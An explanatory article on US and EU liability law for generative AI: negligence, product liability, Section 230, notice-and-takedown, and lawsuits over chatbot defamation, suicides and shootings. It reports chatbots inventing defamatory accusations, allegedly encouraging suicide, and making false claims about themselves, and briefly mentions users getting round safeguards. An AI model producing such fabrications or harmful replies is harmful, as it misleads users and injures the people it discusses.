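# Liability shields for generative AI providers, protections for content hosts, and regulation of end uses

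## Who can be held responsible when an AI model is misused

Generative AI models produce text, images, sound and computer code in response to a person's instructions. Most are general-purpose, so a model that can draft a letter to a landlord can also draft a blackmail note. When someone misuses a model and someone else is harmed, the obvious person to hold liable, or legally responsible for paying for the harm, is the one who misused it. But the victim may also want to sue the company that built the model, or a business that gave the wrongdoer access to it, since companies are usually easier to find and better able to pay.

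Legislators in the United States disagree about whether to allow such suits. Some proposals would shield those who build and distribute models, roughly as a law called Section 230 shields websites from claims over what their users post, and would regulate harmful uses of AI instead. Critics object that a company that can't be sued has less reason to prevent harm. Judging either position requires knowing what would happen without a shield, and the courts have not yet settled several points of that question.

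### The chain from developer to victim

Suppose a fraudster wants to pose as a bank's security department. He asks a chatbot to write a short, courteous warning about an unusual payment and translate it into five languages. He then adds a link to a fake login page and sends the message to ten thousand people. One of them enters her password and loses her savings.

The developer is the company that trained the model, or that substantially changed someone else's model. It chose the training data and decided which requests the model should refuse and how much testing to do before release. It knew that people would use the model to write persuasive messages and that some of those messages would be scams, but it knew nothing of this fraudster. Refusals also can't easily separate fraud from lawful use, because the wording of a bank's security warning is lawful, and the message is a crime because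 the sender is not the bank. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) makes the same point about phishing, the use of fake messages to extract passwords, noting that the capacity that generates phishing emails also drafts legitimate marketing copy.

A model host stores and distributes other people's models. It is involved only if the developer has released an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters ("weights") anyone can download, run and alter. The host can see the files, their description and the number of downloads, and it can take the files down. It cannot see what people type into copies on their own computers or recall those copies.

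The deployer uses the model in a product, here the chatbot. Developer and deployer are often the same company, as with OpenAI, whose ChatGPT runs on its own GPT models. Of the companies in the chain, the deployer has the best view of the fraudster. It may hold his account details, payment card and the text of his requests, and it can close his account. Much of this depends on how people access the model. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 law-review article, notes that a company offering access through its own servers can log what users do. After an attack with downloaded weights, victims will often struggle to show which model the attacker used.

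Only the user knew what the messages were for, and he could have prevented the harm by not committing the crime. He may also be the one person the victim cannot sue. Curl and Rozenshtein write that courts find some wrongdoers difficult or impossible to reach, including anonymous and foreign ones. The email service that carried his message is an intermediary, a service that carries, stores or finds information that others supply. It may have had a last chance to stop him. The victim saw one plausible email and could not tell that a model had written it.

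"Downstream misuse" is lawyers' term for unlawful or harmful use of a model by someone other than its developer or host. "Provider" covers developers, hosts and deployers where the difference between them does not matter.

### The developer under ordinary law

Someone who uses an AI model to write a fraudulent message commits fraud, just as if he had written it by hand. The developer's responsibility is harder to determine. The analysis starts with tort law, the body of law under which people sue over civil wrongs, which applies even without an AI statute. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, observed in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work* that tort liability always exists in the background unless a law explicitly says otherwise, and that Section 230 covers content from third-party users, not software in general.

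**Negligence** is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. Ramakrishnan considers it the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing US law. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, lists the usual elements: the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it, and thereby caused an injury, both in fact and closely enough for the law to count it. The plaintiff must show that each element is more likely than not to be true.

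Our victim would struggle to establish a duty of care, the first element of negligence, because she lost only money and the law imposes a duty to guard against purely financial loss only in narrow circumstances. Ramakrishnan gives a more extreme example, in which a developer carelessly releases an AI sales agent that malfunctions and defrauds a customer by itself. Even then, nobody is liable in negligence under existing doctrine, a gap he calls the "remedial black-hole problem". He wants courts to close it by recognising a duty to take care not to release agents whose acts would be torts or crimes if a person committed them. This duty probably would not help our victim, since the chatbot only drafted a message and a person used it to deceive her.

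Judges also use the duty element to protect ordinary commerce from claims about what customers do later. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American tort law that Ramakrishnan quotes, gives the sale of cars and guns as examples. A car dealer can foresee that some buyers will drive badly, but courts have held that dealers have no duty to check whether a customer has a valid licence. A developer would compare a general-purpose chatbot to these products, and for most uses the comparison seems fair.

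If the victim shows that the developer owed her a duty of care, she must identify something a reasonable developer would have done that this one did not. Then she must show that the omission caused her loss. The fraudster might otherwise have written the email himself or used another chatbot, in which case better safeguards would not have prevented the loss. Courts sometimes relax the burden of proving causation. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), Judge Guido Calabresi held that a jury may infer causation when an act is negligent because it raises the chance of a certain kind of accident, and that kind of accident follows.

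**Product liability** holds the maker of a defective product responsible for the harm it causes, in some forms without proof of carelessness. Courts have not settled whether it applies to AI. According to Ramakrishnan, no state court has clearly resolved whether software is a product or a service. The leading case so far is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over the suicide of a 14-year-old who had used a companion chatbot. A federal trial court in Florida held in 2025 that the chatbot was a product, and the companies agreed to settle in January 2026. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) describes two suits over a ChatGPT user who killed his mother and himself. The plaintiffs in both claim strict liability (liability without fault) as well as negligence. The April ruling in the federal suit decided only whether it should wait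 for the state one.

Even if a chatbot is a product, the scam victim has to show that it is defective. A chatbot that writes a clear and courteous email has worked as its designers intended. She could argue that the missing safeguards are the defect, but that argument soon resembles a negligence claim. Product liability also applies only to products sold or distributed commercially, so Ramakrishnan expects many open-weight releases to fall outside it.

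Responsibility is harder to assign when one company builds the model and another turns it into a product. Courts have been reluctant to hold the maker of a sound component liable because someone else built it into a defective machine. Ramakrishnan applies this reasoning to a university that carelessly retrains a developer's model to diagnose rare diseases and harms a patient. The university may be liable, but he doubts any court would hold the developer strictly liable too. In *Garcia*, however, the court let a claim proceed against Google as a component supplier. According to the legal blog AI Laws, the plaintiff had alleged that Google took part in integrating its model into the chatbot, and that the integration helped make the chatbot defective.

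**Secondary liability** is liability for helping, inducing or profiting from a wrong that another person commits. It fits the scam better than the other two because it treats someone else as the main wrongdoer. However, it can be difficult to prove that the developer knew about the wrong. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court refused to hold social media companies liable for the help their recommendation systems had allegedly given the terrorist group ISIS, partly because it was hard to show that the companies knew of any role in the specific attack. In *Who Is Liable When Generative AI Says Something Harmful?* (Stanford HAI, 2023), Peter Henderson expected plaintiffs suing AI developers to face the same obstacle, as well as free-speech defences. A developer would be much more exposed to liability if it advertised its model to scammers than if it merely failed to stop them.

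### When another person's crime breaks the causal link

The fraudster's decision comes between the developer's conduct and the victim's loss. Courts often treat a third person's deliberate crime as breaking the chain of causation, reasoning that the criminal chose freely and should bear the consequences. Henderson adds an argument that suits AI developers especially well, which is that a user who got round the safeguards with elaborate prompts, or retrained the model to remove them, turned the developer's system into something else.

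But the causal link between the defendant's conduct and the harm may still hold if the risk of the crime is what made that conduct careless. For example, someone who lends a car to a visibly drunk friend cannot escape liability by pointing out that the friend was driving.

Whether a harm was foreseeable then depends a good deal on how broadly one describes the risk. In *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, Abungu (2026) expects plaintiffs injured physically by autonomous AI agents to frame the risk broadly, and defendants to focus on the specific chain of events. The same dispute would arise over a scam. Any developer can foresee that somebody will use a chatbot to write phishing emails, but not which scammer, bank and victim will be involved. Abungu argues that courts should consider broad categories of harm when deciding whether a duty exists, and examine the specific facts closely when deciding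 breach and causation.

The developer's case against liability weakens most when it knows something about a particular user. In April, The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, excerpted a complaint against OpenAI by a woman who alleges sustained harassment and threats. One of her claims is negligent entrustment, the doctrine behind the borrowed-car example. She argues that OpenAI had to take reasonable care in deciding whether to "provide, restore, or continue access" for users it knew, or should have known, were likely to endanger others.

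Teachers, students and a principal have sued OpenAI over the February 2026 shooting at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. They allege that OpenAI knew the suspect was planning the attack and chose not to warn the authorities, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). The province sued in September, as Moon (2026) reports in *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*. Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting* summarises the province's complaint, which alleges that staff flagged the shooter's chats as dangerous and that the company's leaders rejected a recommendation to tell the police.

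OpenAI is contesting these allegations. Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* that the company had filed dozens of motions to dismiss the suits by mid-September. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that, in a separate case over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn.

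In the scam example, the victim has a weak claim against the deployer if the fraudster had only just started using the chatbot. The claim would be stronger if the deployer had kept the fraudster's account open after several complaints, though the problem of purely financial loss would remain. This argument works only against a company that can cut off a user's access, which a developer can't do once it has published its model's weights.

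Commentators disagree about how far liability for misuse should extend. The AI researcher Andrew Ng has argued that liability should attach only to specific applications, never to the underlying models. Ramakrishnan calls a complete exemption indefensible, but he also rejects automatic liability. In his example, a model makes sending email far more efficient, and a criminal uses it to spread malicious software to more computers. He finds it implausible that the developer should be liable simply because releasing the model made this possible.

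### Four kinds of protection

People on both sides of the debate use "shield" and "immunity" loosely, for legal devices that leave a victim in very different positions.

| Protection | How it works | What the scam victim has left against the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Immunity | Bars a claim outright, whatever the defendant knew or did within its scope | Nothing within that scope, even with proof that the developer knew of the fraudster |
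| Safe harbour | Protects the defendant only while it meets stated conditions | A claim under ordinary law, if the developer broke a condition |
| Defence inside one statute | Defeats claims under that statute and no others | Negligence and any other claim from outside the statute |
| Preemption | Federal law displaces state law | Whatever federal law provides, which may be nothing |

A policy's label does not reliably show whether it is an immunity or a safe harbour. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, describes a policy of granting "immunity" from liability in exchange for outside audits and public disclosures. If a company loses this protection when it stops disclosing, the policy is a safe harbour, and its value to the public depends on how demanding its conditions are. The best-known condition for hosts of online content is notice and takedown, which requires a host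 to remove unlawful material once someone tells the host about it.

A defence in one statute doesn't necessarily protect a developer from claims under other laws. Suppose a state passes an AI act that fines deceptive uses but excuses developers whose customers break it. The state cannot fine the developer under the act, but a victim can still sue for negligence. Because negligence is mostly state law, a federal statute could preempt, or override, that claim. A broadly worded statute could bar such claims across the country, while a narrow one might displace only state laws written specifically for AI and still let the victim sue.

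Legislatures can also limit defenses against liability. In 2025, California enacted AB 316, which stops defendants from escaping responsibility by arguing that an AI system acted autonomously.

### Regulating the use

End-use regulation governs the people who use AI and what they do with it, not how developers build or release models. The plainest example is a general fraud law, which forbids obtaining money by deception and would have applied to our fraudster's conduct even before chatbots existed. Curl and Rozenshtein say such duties stay the same when the tool changes, so a lawyer must check the citations in a court filing whether they came from a legal database or a language model.

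Other end-use rules mention AI explicitly. A legislature might require any bank that uses AI to assess loan applications to have a loan officer sign off on high-stakes decisions. The duty falls on the bank because it is lending the money, and the company that trained the model does not have to do anything. Critics of such rules worry that the officer will approve whatever the software recommends.

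Neither rule protects the developer. A legislature could pass the lending rule and leave negligence law unchanged, so that an applicant harmed by a faulty model might still try to sue its developer. It could shield developers and add no rules on use, leaving victims to rely on existing general law against the user. It could also do both, as the proposals discussed here recommend, or do neither and let the courts decide case by case.

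Curl and Rozenshtein observe that if only people who misuse a model are liable, developers can keep releasing general-purpose models without being liable for every possible abuse. Supporters see this as a reason to combine a liability shield for developers with regulation of end uses. But if the user can't be reached, as when a fraudster is abroad under a false name, the victim may bear the loss because the developer is immune.

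American law accepted a drawback of that kind when it shielded websites from liability for what their users post. A site with millions of users cannot read everything they post, and if it were liable for every unlawful post, it would probably delete much lawful speech too. A model developer can make a similar argument, since it also serves millions of people and seldom knows what they are doing. But the model wrote the fraudster's message rather than just transmitting it, and the developer had shaped how the model would respond. The laws, bills and lawsuits of the past few years test whether the reasons for protecting hosts of other people's content also apply to model developers.

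## Section 230 and the question of who creates a chatbot's answer

Section 230 is a federal law that protects online services from most lawsuits over what their users post. Congress passed it in 1996, a year after a New York court ruling gave those services a good reason not to moderate posts.

The New York case began when an anonymous user of an investing bulletin board on Prodigy, an early online service, accused a brokerage called Stratton Oakmont of fraud. The firm sued Prodigy for defamation, meaning a false statement that damages a reputation. In 1991, a federal court had rejected a similar claim against CompuServe, a rival service, because CompuServe did not review what it carried and so resembled a bookshop more than a newspaper. Prodigy, however, advertised itself as suitable for families, ran software that screened out offensive words and appointed people to enforce its rules. In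 *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), the judge held that these efforts made Prodigy liable as a publisher for its users' posts, which meant that a service could lower its legal risk by not reviewing posts.

Representatives Chris Cox and Ron Wyden wrote Section 230 to let sites delete some posts without becoming liable for the rest. Under its main clause, (c)(1), courts may not treat a "provider or user of an interactive computer service" as the "publisher or speaker" of information "provided by another information content provider". Under (c)(2), a service is not liable for removing, in good faith, material that it considers obscene, violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable".

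For AI, the important word in (c)(1) is "another". Congress defined an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information". A newspaper can be liable for the articles on its website but not for the readers' comments underneath. The words "in part" mean that a text can have two creators, and neither can avoid liability just because the other helped create it.

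Section 230 also does not protect providers from federal criminal prosecution, intellectual property claims, claims under communications privacy law or, since 2018, certain claims over sex trafficking. Copyright has its own system of safe harbours.

### How courts fixed its reach

In April 1995, days after the Oklahoma City bombing, someone posted advertisements on AOL for T-shirts that joked about the attack. The posts listed the phone number of Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with them, and callers threatened to kill him. AOL removed the first post after he complained, but more appeared, and he sued the company for reacting too slowly. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court held that Section 230 barred his claim even though AOL knew about the posts. The judges reasoned that if notice created liability, a service would have to make a legal judgment after every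 complaint, and the easiest response would be to delete whatever anyone complained about. Zeran never found out who wrote the posts, so he could not sue that person instead.

*Zeran* made Section 230 an immunity rather than a safe harbour, because a host keeps its protection even after it learns of the unlawful post. Courts then had to decide when a site had shaped a post so much that it had helped create it. Roommates.com, which matched people looking for shared housing, required subscribers to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and used the answers to decide which listings each person saw. Fair-housing groups sued for discrimination. In 2008 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that Section 230 did not protect the site for the required questions or the filtering based on them, but did protect it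 for a blank box in which subscribers could write whatever they liked.

The judges asked whether the site had materially contributed to what made the content unlawful. Correcting a user's spelling does not count. One of their examples of an edit that does count was removing the word "not" from a message reading "[Name] did not steal the artwork", which makes the message defamatory.

### Four false answers about a dentist

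Before a court decides who created a chatbot's answer, it has to decide whether the defendant runs an interactive computer service and whether the claim treats the defendant as a publisher or speaker. A chatbot that runs on a company's servers should qualify as such a service. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, think this is less clear for a model running offline on a user's own device, because the statutory definition refers to multiple users accessing a server. A defamation claim always treats the defendant as a publisher, but a claim about a product's dangerous design may not. In April 2026 the highest court in Massachusetts rejected Meta's Section 230 defence to claims that Instagram's design harms children, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta From Claims* (2026).

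Suppose both conditions hold, and consider four texts about a dentist, Dr Reed. All four are false.

In the first example, someone asks an AI search tool about Dr Reed, and it quotes a patient's online review: "Dr Reed was drunk when she operated on me." Section 230 protection is strongest here because the patient wrote the sentence, and is therefore the information content provider, while the tool only found it. Courts have long treated search results this way. Colin O'Kroley sued over a Google snippet in which his name followed a phrase about indecency with a child. The phrase came from a different case printed next to his in a law report, and only an ellipsis separated the two. The Sixth Circuit ruled for Google in 2016.

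An answer that only quotes its source can still mislead. Henderson and his co-authors discuss a system that was asked what to do during a seizure and reversed a medical page's advice by quoting its list of things not to do. They expect courts to be less willing to protect a company when the harm comes from the context its system adds. In *O'Kroley*, however, Google won even though the harm came from placing two accurate fragments side by side.

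In the second text, the tool summarises forty reviews and reports that several patients say Dr Reed drinks at work. If several patients did say so, the company has a good argument for protection. In *Kimzey v. Yelp* (2016), the Ninth Circuit protected Yelp's star rating, which is a kind of summary calculated from users' reviews. But if the reviews defend her against a rumour and the summary turns the rumour into an accusation, the tool has in effect deleted the "not" from what the patients wrote. A court can distinguish these cases only by comparing the summary with its sources, sentence by sentence, and one answer may contain both protected and unprotected sentences.

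A German court has already considered this kind of summary, though under different law. The Regional Court of Munich issued a temporary injunction against Google after its AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, falsely linked two publishers to scams. Techdirt reports that the court found the AI had confused the publishers with other companies and drawn connections that appeared in none of the linked pages. The court treated the overview as Google's own content.

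In the third text, a chatbot answers a neutral question about Dr Reed by stating that the licensing board suspended her for drinking. No board did this, and no web page says so. Protection is weakest here because no other person provided the accusation. The company could argue that everything a model writes derives from text that other people wrote, but that argument would also cover a columnist who learned to write by reading newspapers. Although the model's vocabulary and style do come from other people's text, nobody in the training data accused Dr Reed of anything.

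The company could also argue that the chatbot itself is the other "information content provider". The statute defines that term to cover persons and entities, and a chatbot fits neither well. The law professor Eugene Volokh, in an article quoted by Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online*, warned that immunity for AI libel would cut off the victim's recourse "against anyone", because the statement has no human author.

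The fourth text is one that a user requested in detail. A former patient tells a chatbot that Dr Reed operated drunk on 3 March, supplies an invented quotation from a nurse, and asks for a news report. The chatbot adds a headline and tidy paragraphs, and the patient posts the result. The defamatory content came from the patient. Of the texts a model composes itself, this one gives the company its strongest claim to Section 230 protection, and Henderson and colleagues say that copying more from the prompt makes a model more like a platform. The claim weakens with each damaging detail the model adds. It is weaker still if the user supplies only an aim. When someone asks how to make a poison, for example, the dangerous part of the answer comes from the model.

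### The argument over generated text

Jess Miers, now a law professor at the University of Akron, argued in 2023 that Section 230 should protect ChatGPT and similar tools. Henderson and his co-authors say her view depends on how much the output derives from other people's content. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, also favoured protection. Miers has since changed her reading of the statute. She told Reason that chatbots express their developers' editorial choices, which makes providers "at least partial 'creators'" and puts them outside Section 230. She still finds it hard to justify liability when a company has taken reasonable precautions and a user deliberately gets round them. She now wants legislation to create a new immunity for text with mixed authorship.

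Cox, who helped write the law, thinks it gives no defence when ChatGPT creates unlawful content. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, also thinks the law does not protect generated text, as do Volokh and fellow law professor Jane Bambauer in the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026). Opponents of protection often cite Supreme Court Justice Neil Gorsuch. During the 2023 argument in *Gonzalez v. Google*, a case about YouTube's recommendations of terrorist videos, he said that AI now "generates poetry" and "polemics", that this goes beyond "picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting content", and that such material "is not protected".

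Neither Cox's statement nor Gorsuch's remark binds a court. Cox spoke 27 years after the vote. Gorsuch made his remark while questioning a lawyer, told the lawyer to assume it was right, and moved on to recommendations. The Supreme Court then decided *Gonzalez* without interpreting Section 230. The better argument against protection comes from the statute's wording, which covers only information provided by another provider, and no other provider supplied the invented claim that Dr Reed had been suspended.

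Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley reject both a rule that would always protect generative AI and one that never would. They place systems on a spectrum from a search engine that retrieves text to a "creative engine". They doubt that Section 230 will often cover generative models, most of which work near the creative end.

Their main worry is that the test might favor companies that do less to prevent harm. For example, two companies might offer products that answer questions from people in distress. One company's product copies passages from the web, including some that encourage suicide. The other company hires people to write careful answers and trains its model on them. The first company can say that strangers wrote the passages. The second has replaced the strangers' words with its own, so it may lose immunity and run some risk of liability if the training sometimes fails. They write that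 companies that put their "head in the sand" may be immune while those that intervene may not. Prodigy was in the same position as the second company in 1995.

Companies often improve a model by having people rate its answers. Ratings that users give without direction from the company might count as third-party content, whereas examples written by paid contractors look like the company's own speech. But the contractors' examples are safer, because users can manipulate ratings. A company's intervention may also create evidence against it by showing that it knew what its model could produce.

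The warning about immunity applies mainly to products that might or might not qualify for it, such as AI search tools that could either quote sources or paraphrase them. A company whose chatbot composes every sentence probably has little Section 230 protection to lose, so the statute gives it no reason to avoid safety training. The paper proposes reading (c)(2) generously, so that a developer who would otherwise face no liability does not incur it by trying in good faith to remove false speech. It concedes that courts may not extend a clause about removing other people's material to a model that writes its own.

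Losing Section 230 protection does not by itself make a company liable. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a court let relatives of murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers, but only after the publisher had conceded that it intended to assist murderers. A chatbot company will rarely concede anything similar. A public figure who sues for defamation must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. A company that never saw the sentence its model wrote can usually deny both knowledge and recklessness.

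Henderson and his colleagues find this result troubling. They would give a safe harbour to developers who used standard practices to reduce the risk of false speech. They oppose strict liability, partly because a company could protect itself by training a model to say only pleasant things about everyone, which would hide the truth about people who have done harm.

### The first rulings on text written by AI

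The most relevant rulings involve Meta's advertising tools. Victims of a share fraud sued Meta over advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. The fraudsters had promoted a cheap Chinese stock so they could sell their own shares at an inflated price. *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (2026) describes one advertisement in which the television investor Kevin O'Leary appeared to be promoting a private group for stock tips.

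In *Bouck v. Meta Platforms*, decided on 24 March 2026, the plaintiffs alleged that the fraudsters had used Advantage+ Creative, a Meta tool that generates new text and images around an advertiser's message. An advertiser might ask for an ad promising enormous weekly returns and receive several. Judge Richard Seeborg, of the federal trial court in San Francisco, accepted that the tool would not have produced the language without the fraudsters' prompting. But he wrote that the language was "still the creation of Meta" and refused to dismiss the case under Section 230.

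On the same day, Seeborg dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta Platforms*. Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026) compares the two decisions. The *Suddeth* plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms had spread the fraudulent advertisements. Seeborg held that Section 230 covered this, because the fraudsters alone had chosen the lies and Meta's tools for distributing them were neutral. Both cases involved the same judge, company and type of fraud, but the result was different when the plaintiffs alleged that Meta's software had written some of the words.

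*Bouck* weakens a company's defense of the fourth text about Dr Reed, since the advertisers in that case also knew what they wanted. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, lawyers at Katten, think Seeborg was wrong. They argue that a generative tool is as neutral as an algorithm that distributes posts, because it works the same way whether or not the advertiser is honest. But a tool that treats honest and dishonest users alike can still write the false sentence. The question under *Roommates.com* is who contributed the unlawful part. That depends on whether the software invented promises or merely rephrased the advertiser's, a factual question the court in *Bouck* never reached.

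A trial court made the ruling on the assumption that the plaintiffs' allegations were true. On 11 June Seeborg dismissed the case on another ground, which followed from the argument that had got the plaintiffs past Section 230. If Meta had helped to write the advertisements, the suit concerned Meta's own false statements about securities, and a 1998 federal statute prevents plaintiffs from bringing such suits under state law. A second judge in the same district followed him on the securities point in July. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) describes a wider trend in which courts hesitate to apply the shield at an early stage when plaintiffs allege that AI tools contributed materially to unlawful content.

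### Defamation by chatbot

The two best-known American libel cases against chatbot companies have so far depended on ordinary defamation law. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, Walters, a radio host, sued in Georgia because ChatGPT had falsely said he had been accused of embezzling from a nonprofit. AI Standard of Care, a legal information site, reports that the court denied OpenAI's motion to dismiss without ruling definitively on Section 230. OpenAI won in May 2025, after both sides had gathered evidence. The judge found that a reasonable reader in the user's position would not have taken the output as fact, given the warnings he had seen. Walters also had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that this output would probably be false.

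Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, is suing Google over 22 statements that its AI products made between August and October 2025, including invented accusations of sexual assault and an invented criminal conviction. Google did not rely on Section 230 in its motion to dismiss. It assumed, for the purposes of the motion, that an AI output can be defamatory, but argued that Starbuck had not properly alleged damage, publication to other people or actual malice. Adams (2026), in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, rejected all three arguments on 24 July.

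The decision shows how little a Delaware plaintiff must allege at the start of a case. Starbuck relies partly on the chatbot's own statements that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users and that Google had deliberately built in a bias against people like him. This is poor evidence, because chatbots make up facts about themselves as readily as about anyone else. Judge Meghan Adams held only that she couldn't rule it out before the parties had exchanged evidence.

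Starbuck's stronger evidence is that he complained to Google before any of the 22 statements. He posted publicly to the company and its executives from December 2023, and his letters reached its legal department in July and August 2025. Kenneth Zeran's complaints to AOL did not help his case, because Section 230 protected AOL whether or not it knew about the defamatory posts. If Section 230 does not protect Google, Starbuck's complaints may help to prove actual malice.

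### Suicides and shootings

Character.AI did not invoke Section 230 in *Garcia*, the suit over a 14-year-old's suicide, according to AI Standard of Care. The company relied instead on the First Amendment. Judge Anne Conway was not prepared to hold, at that early stage, that the chatbot's output was speech. In May 2025 she let claims proceed against the company, its two founders and Google, as the plaintiff's lawyers announced in TJLP's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025). The case later settled, so no appeals court will review her decision.

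OpenAI has pleaded Section 230 in at least one such case. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued the company in San Francisco for wrongful death, product liability and negligence. In its answer, OpenAI argued among other things that he had broken its terms of use, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI also argued in the answer that Section 230 bars the family's claims, according to *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*.

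The Section 230 defence looks difficult because Adam's parents are suing over the replies, which ChatGPT composed. OpenAI could argue that Adam steered the conversation through his own messages, as the former patient steered the report about Dr Reed, but asking for help with a plan is different from writing the reply. The product liability claim may avoid Section 230 altogether if the court sees it as a complaint about design.

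Seven more suits followed in California in November 2025 on behalf of six adults and one teenager. Fortune (2025) lists claims of wrongful death, assisted suicide, involuntary manslaughter and negligence. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reports that a year later the families were still waiting to learn whether OpenAI could be held liable.

OpenAI has denied knowing of the gunman's plans before the Florida State University shooting and has also raised a free-speech defence. The widow of one victim disputes that defence, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. Free speech could be a more useful defence for AI companies than Section 230 because it does not depend on someone else having written the words.

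State governments have found a way to sue that largely avoids the question of authorship. The Florida Department of Legal Affairs accuses OpenAI of violating the state's deceptive practices law by misrepresenting ChatGPT, and alleges that the product has aided mass shooters and encouraged suicides. OpenAI's descriptions of its own product don't come from another provider, so Section 230(c)(1) gives it little protection against that part of the claim. A federal judge sent the case back to Florida's courts in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). On 14 October, eight more states, from Arizona to West Virginia, filed separate but coordinated suits against the company (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

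By late 2026, Section 230 had come up in a ruling on an advertising tool and as a pleaded defence in *Raine*, but no appellate court had decided whether it covers a chatbot's answer. Companies may be reluctant to seek such a decision, because a clear loss would apply to every later case and they have been able to fight on other grounds.

Section 230 also protects companies less than it did, at least in the western states. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) explains that in August 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled in *California v. Meta* that Section 230 is a defence to liability, not a right to avoid being sued. A company that loses the argument early in a case can no longer appeal immediately. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, objects that services will have to pay for long lawsuits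 that they would eventually have won. An AI company with a debatable defence would have to hand over internal documents, and perhaps go through a trial, before an appeals court considers who wrote the chatbot's answer.

Services that carry other people's speech still win some of the hardest cases. In November, New York's highest court held that social media companies are not liable for the 2022 mass shooting in Buffalo (Goldman, 2026, *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting*).

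### Bills to exclude AI

Congress could settle the question by amending Section 230. In June 2023 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced S. 1993, the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act. The bill would have removed an online service's immunity from civil claims and criminal charges when the underlying conduct "involves the use or provision of generative artificial intelligence". It would have kept the protection in (c)(2) for removing objectionable material.

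Under the bill, Dr Reed would not have had to argue about who invented her suspension. But the bill was worded so broadly that a site offering an AI tool for polishing posts could have lost its protection for a libel that a user had written entirely himself and then polished with the tool. Reason calls a blanket exclusion a big mistake because of problems like this, and predicts that smaller companies would withdraw useful products. Henderson and his co-authors also noted that a bill to exclude AI suggests that the existing law might cover it.

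Hawley tried to pass the bill without a recorded vote, which requires every senator's consent, but Ted Cruz objected (Fortune, 2025). S. 1993 lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. Any successor not passed by the end of the present Congress, in January 2027, will also lapse.

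## Notice-and-takedown rules and why they fit generated output badly

Section 230 does not cover copyright, so a website whose users post pirated films needs protection from another law. Congress provided it in 1998, when the Digital Millennium Copyright Act added Section 512 to the Copyright Act. Two years later the European Union adopted a similar scheme for almost every kind of illegal content. Both are safe harbours that rely largely on notice and takedown.

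Legislators designed notice-and-takedown rules for a fixed item that a user has uploaded to a known address, so the rules are a poor fit for chatbots, which compose a new answer each time someone asks. Extending them to AI models might still seem a sensible compromise, because it would expose developers to less risk than ordinary liability but more than an immunity would.

### How Section 512 works

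Section 512 protects four activities: carrying data across a network, keeping temporary copies to speed up delivery (caching), storing what users upload, and linking to material elsewhere, as search engines do. A company that qualifies owes no damages for infringement from that activity, though a court can still order it to block material or close an account.

Suppose a user uploads a scene from a film to a video site. The site is protected while it neither knows of the infringement nor has seen facts that make it obvious. The studio can send a notice to the agent the site has registered with the Copyright Office. The notice must name the film and give enough information for the site to find the copy. To stay protected, the site must then promptly take the scene down and tell the uploader.

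If she thinks the studio is wrong, perhaps because her video is a parody, she can send a counter-notice. In it she states under penalty of perjury that she believes the removal was a mistake, and agrees that a federal court can hear the dispute. The site passes the counter-notice to the studio and must put the video back 10 to 14 business days after receiving it, unless the studio has gone to court by then.

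A site forfeits protection if it ignores a valid notice or an infringement it knows about, or if it profits directly from infringement that it could control. Companies in all four groups must also adopt and apply a policy of closing the accounts of repeat infringers. They don't have to search for infringement themselves. A company that fails to meet one of these conditions loses a defence, but the copyright owner still has to prove the claim.

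### The European version

The EU's rules began in the E-Commerce Directive of 2000 and are now in Articles 4 to 8 of the Digital Services Act. Article 4 covers companies that merely carry data ("mere conduit"), Article 5 covers caching, and Article 6 covers hosting. No article specifically covers search engines.

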